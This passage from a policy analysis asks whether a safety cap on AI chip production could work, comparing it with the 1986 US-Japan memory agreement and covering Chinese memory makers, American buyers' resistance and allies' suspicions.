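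| Distance from the leaders | About two years on the 1M chip | Three to four years on high-bandwidth memory, by a 2025 estimate |

The last row matters most for AI chips. CXMT had reportedly sent Huawei samples of HBM3, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, by October 2025, with large-scale production due in 2026. Analysts put CXMT three to four years behind the leaders (DIGITIMES, *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*). In late November 2026, no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026). Huawei was shipping memory of its own without saying who made it. It has also designed a new version, which it will present at a chip conference in February 2027 (Sumahon, *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で*, 2026).

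Huawei's AI processors are also in short supply. In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next processor by nine months but admitted that production could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Chinese companies had raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50 percent within two months, according to the Russian technology site CNews, which blames the cost of imported memory for slowing China's efforts to replace foreign chips. Firms with these constraints can do little to fill a gap left by TSMC.

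If the capped producers supply 95 of every 100 units of new AI computing power and outsiders supply 5, a 20 percent cut by the capped producers removes 19 units. Outsiders would have to nearly triple their output, to 14.5 units, to replace half of that loss, and increase it almost fivefold, to 24 units, to replace all of it. Japan's restraint was easier to undo because it covered only about three-quarters of the DRAM market, but Korean firms still took years to do so.

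So the fourth premise is reasonable for the next few years and gets weaker after that. Whether it holds also depends on which products the cap covers. A limit on all advanced memory would keep DRAM scarce and give CXMT more money to catch up. A limit on high-bandwidth memory alone might do the opposite, because Samsung and SK Hynix could use the spare capacity to make ordinary DRAM, which would lower the prices CXMT depends on.

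A safety cap has another problem that the memory agreement did not. Any extra DRAMs that Korean firms sold in 1988 meant only some lost business for American chipmakers. But if China alone kept expanding its AI computing, many American officials would consider the cap a failure even if total output fell. This is a reason to seek China's agreement first, as the MIRI draft does, and a cap that included China would depend much less on pressing allies.

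### American buyers

Computer makers took more than two years to organize against the price floors of 1986, partly because they had not expected to pay for them. Cloud companies and AI developers would see the cost of a cap at once. They are among the richest companies in the world, and they are still trying to buy more chips. North American cloud companies signed multi-year supply contracts and then ordered extra server memory, according to *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026) and *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가* (Park, 2026).

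American industry has already helped defeat one limit on chip quantities. American companies and allied governments protested against the Biden administration's limits on other countries' chip imports, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Those limits would not have restricted American purchases. Bown finds that American chip companies, which had demanded government action in the 1980s, also opposed the earlier tariffs and export controls against China, although they shared the government's concerns.

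The best reply is that a cap would affect all the large buyers alike. An AI company may care more about having as many chips as its rivals than about having a particular number. Companies that already own large stocks would gain an advantage, because newcomers would have to pay more to catch up. The largest buyers might therefore accept a cap they could not stop, especially if it allotted chips by past purchases. Startups, universities and smaller countries would lose out, much as small computer assemblers did in 1988, and would have good reason to call the arrangement a cartel.

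Buyers have also lived with the present memory shortage, though with difficulty. Park reports that contracts limit prices on about half of all DRAM purchases, and that PC and phone makers can hardly absorb further increases. But no government chose to create this shortage. Under a cap, buyers would know whom to blame from the first day, so the fifth premise is the hardest to defend.

### A different purpose

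In 1986 the United States wanted higher prices to help its own chipmakers, and Japan's production cuts were a means to that end. The aim of a safety cap would be fewer chips, and higher prices would be a side effect. American companies would bear much of the cost. Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell, cloud companies would have fewer to buy, and the limit on factories in Asia would also apply to Micron and to TSMC's factories in Arizona.

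An AI chip cap would hurt American buyers as much as foreign ones, which would make the demand more legitimate. It would weaken the Europeans' old complaint that two governments were raising a component's price for everyone else. Accepting a large loss would also give other countries some evidence that Washington believes in the danger it describes. And Washington could make a better case for the cap under the national-security exception in trade law than it could for protecting memory makers.

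An official in Taipei or Seoul who hears a safety argument from the United States, however, will wonder whether technological leadership is the real aim. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says in its statement on the November rule that the United States is committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology, and it includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in its general mission (BIS (2026)). China called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)) and would surely say the same about a cap it had not agreed to. Even South Korea has reason to be wary, because the rule sharply cut back a fast procedure for approving chips through packaging companies. Lee Hyung-doo (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, reports concern about the effects on Samsung's contract chipmaking and on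 Korean packaging firms.

The American campaign to bring factories home would cause the most suspicion among allies. While output is growing, TSMC can build in Arizona without closing anything in Taiwan. Under a fixed total, every extra chip the United States makes is one that Taiwan or South Korea is not allowed to make. If Washington asked for a cap while still pressing for new American factories, its allies could reasonably see the cap as a way to take their industry. Washington could address this by fixing each country's share at the present level, but it would then have to give up much of what it won in the tariff deals of 2025 and 2026.

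Threats make the problem worse. Washington has used tariffs to get investment from these same governments, so a tariff threat would make a cap look like another commercial demand. An ally that already feared advanced AI would need less pressing, and might ask mainly for inspections and a fair share under the cap. An ally without that fear would look for ways to comply only on paper, as Japan did with its vague promise about third countries.

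A safety cap would also lack the support from chipmakers that sustained the 1986 agreement. Irwin points out that such an agreement needs monitoring and renewal, which gave the American industry a reason to stay in constant contact with officials. The companies watched Japanese prices and complained whenever they saw a breach, because they stood to profit from enforcement. Under an AI chip cap, the firms that know most about production would mostly profit from looser limits. Governments would need their own inspectors and would have to keep funding them after the first alarm about AI had passed.
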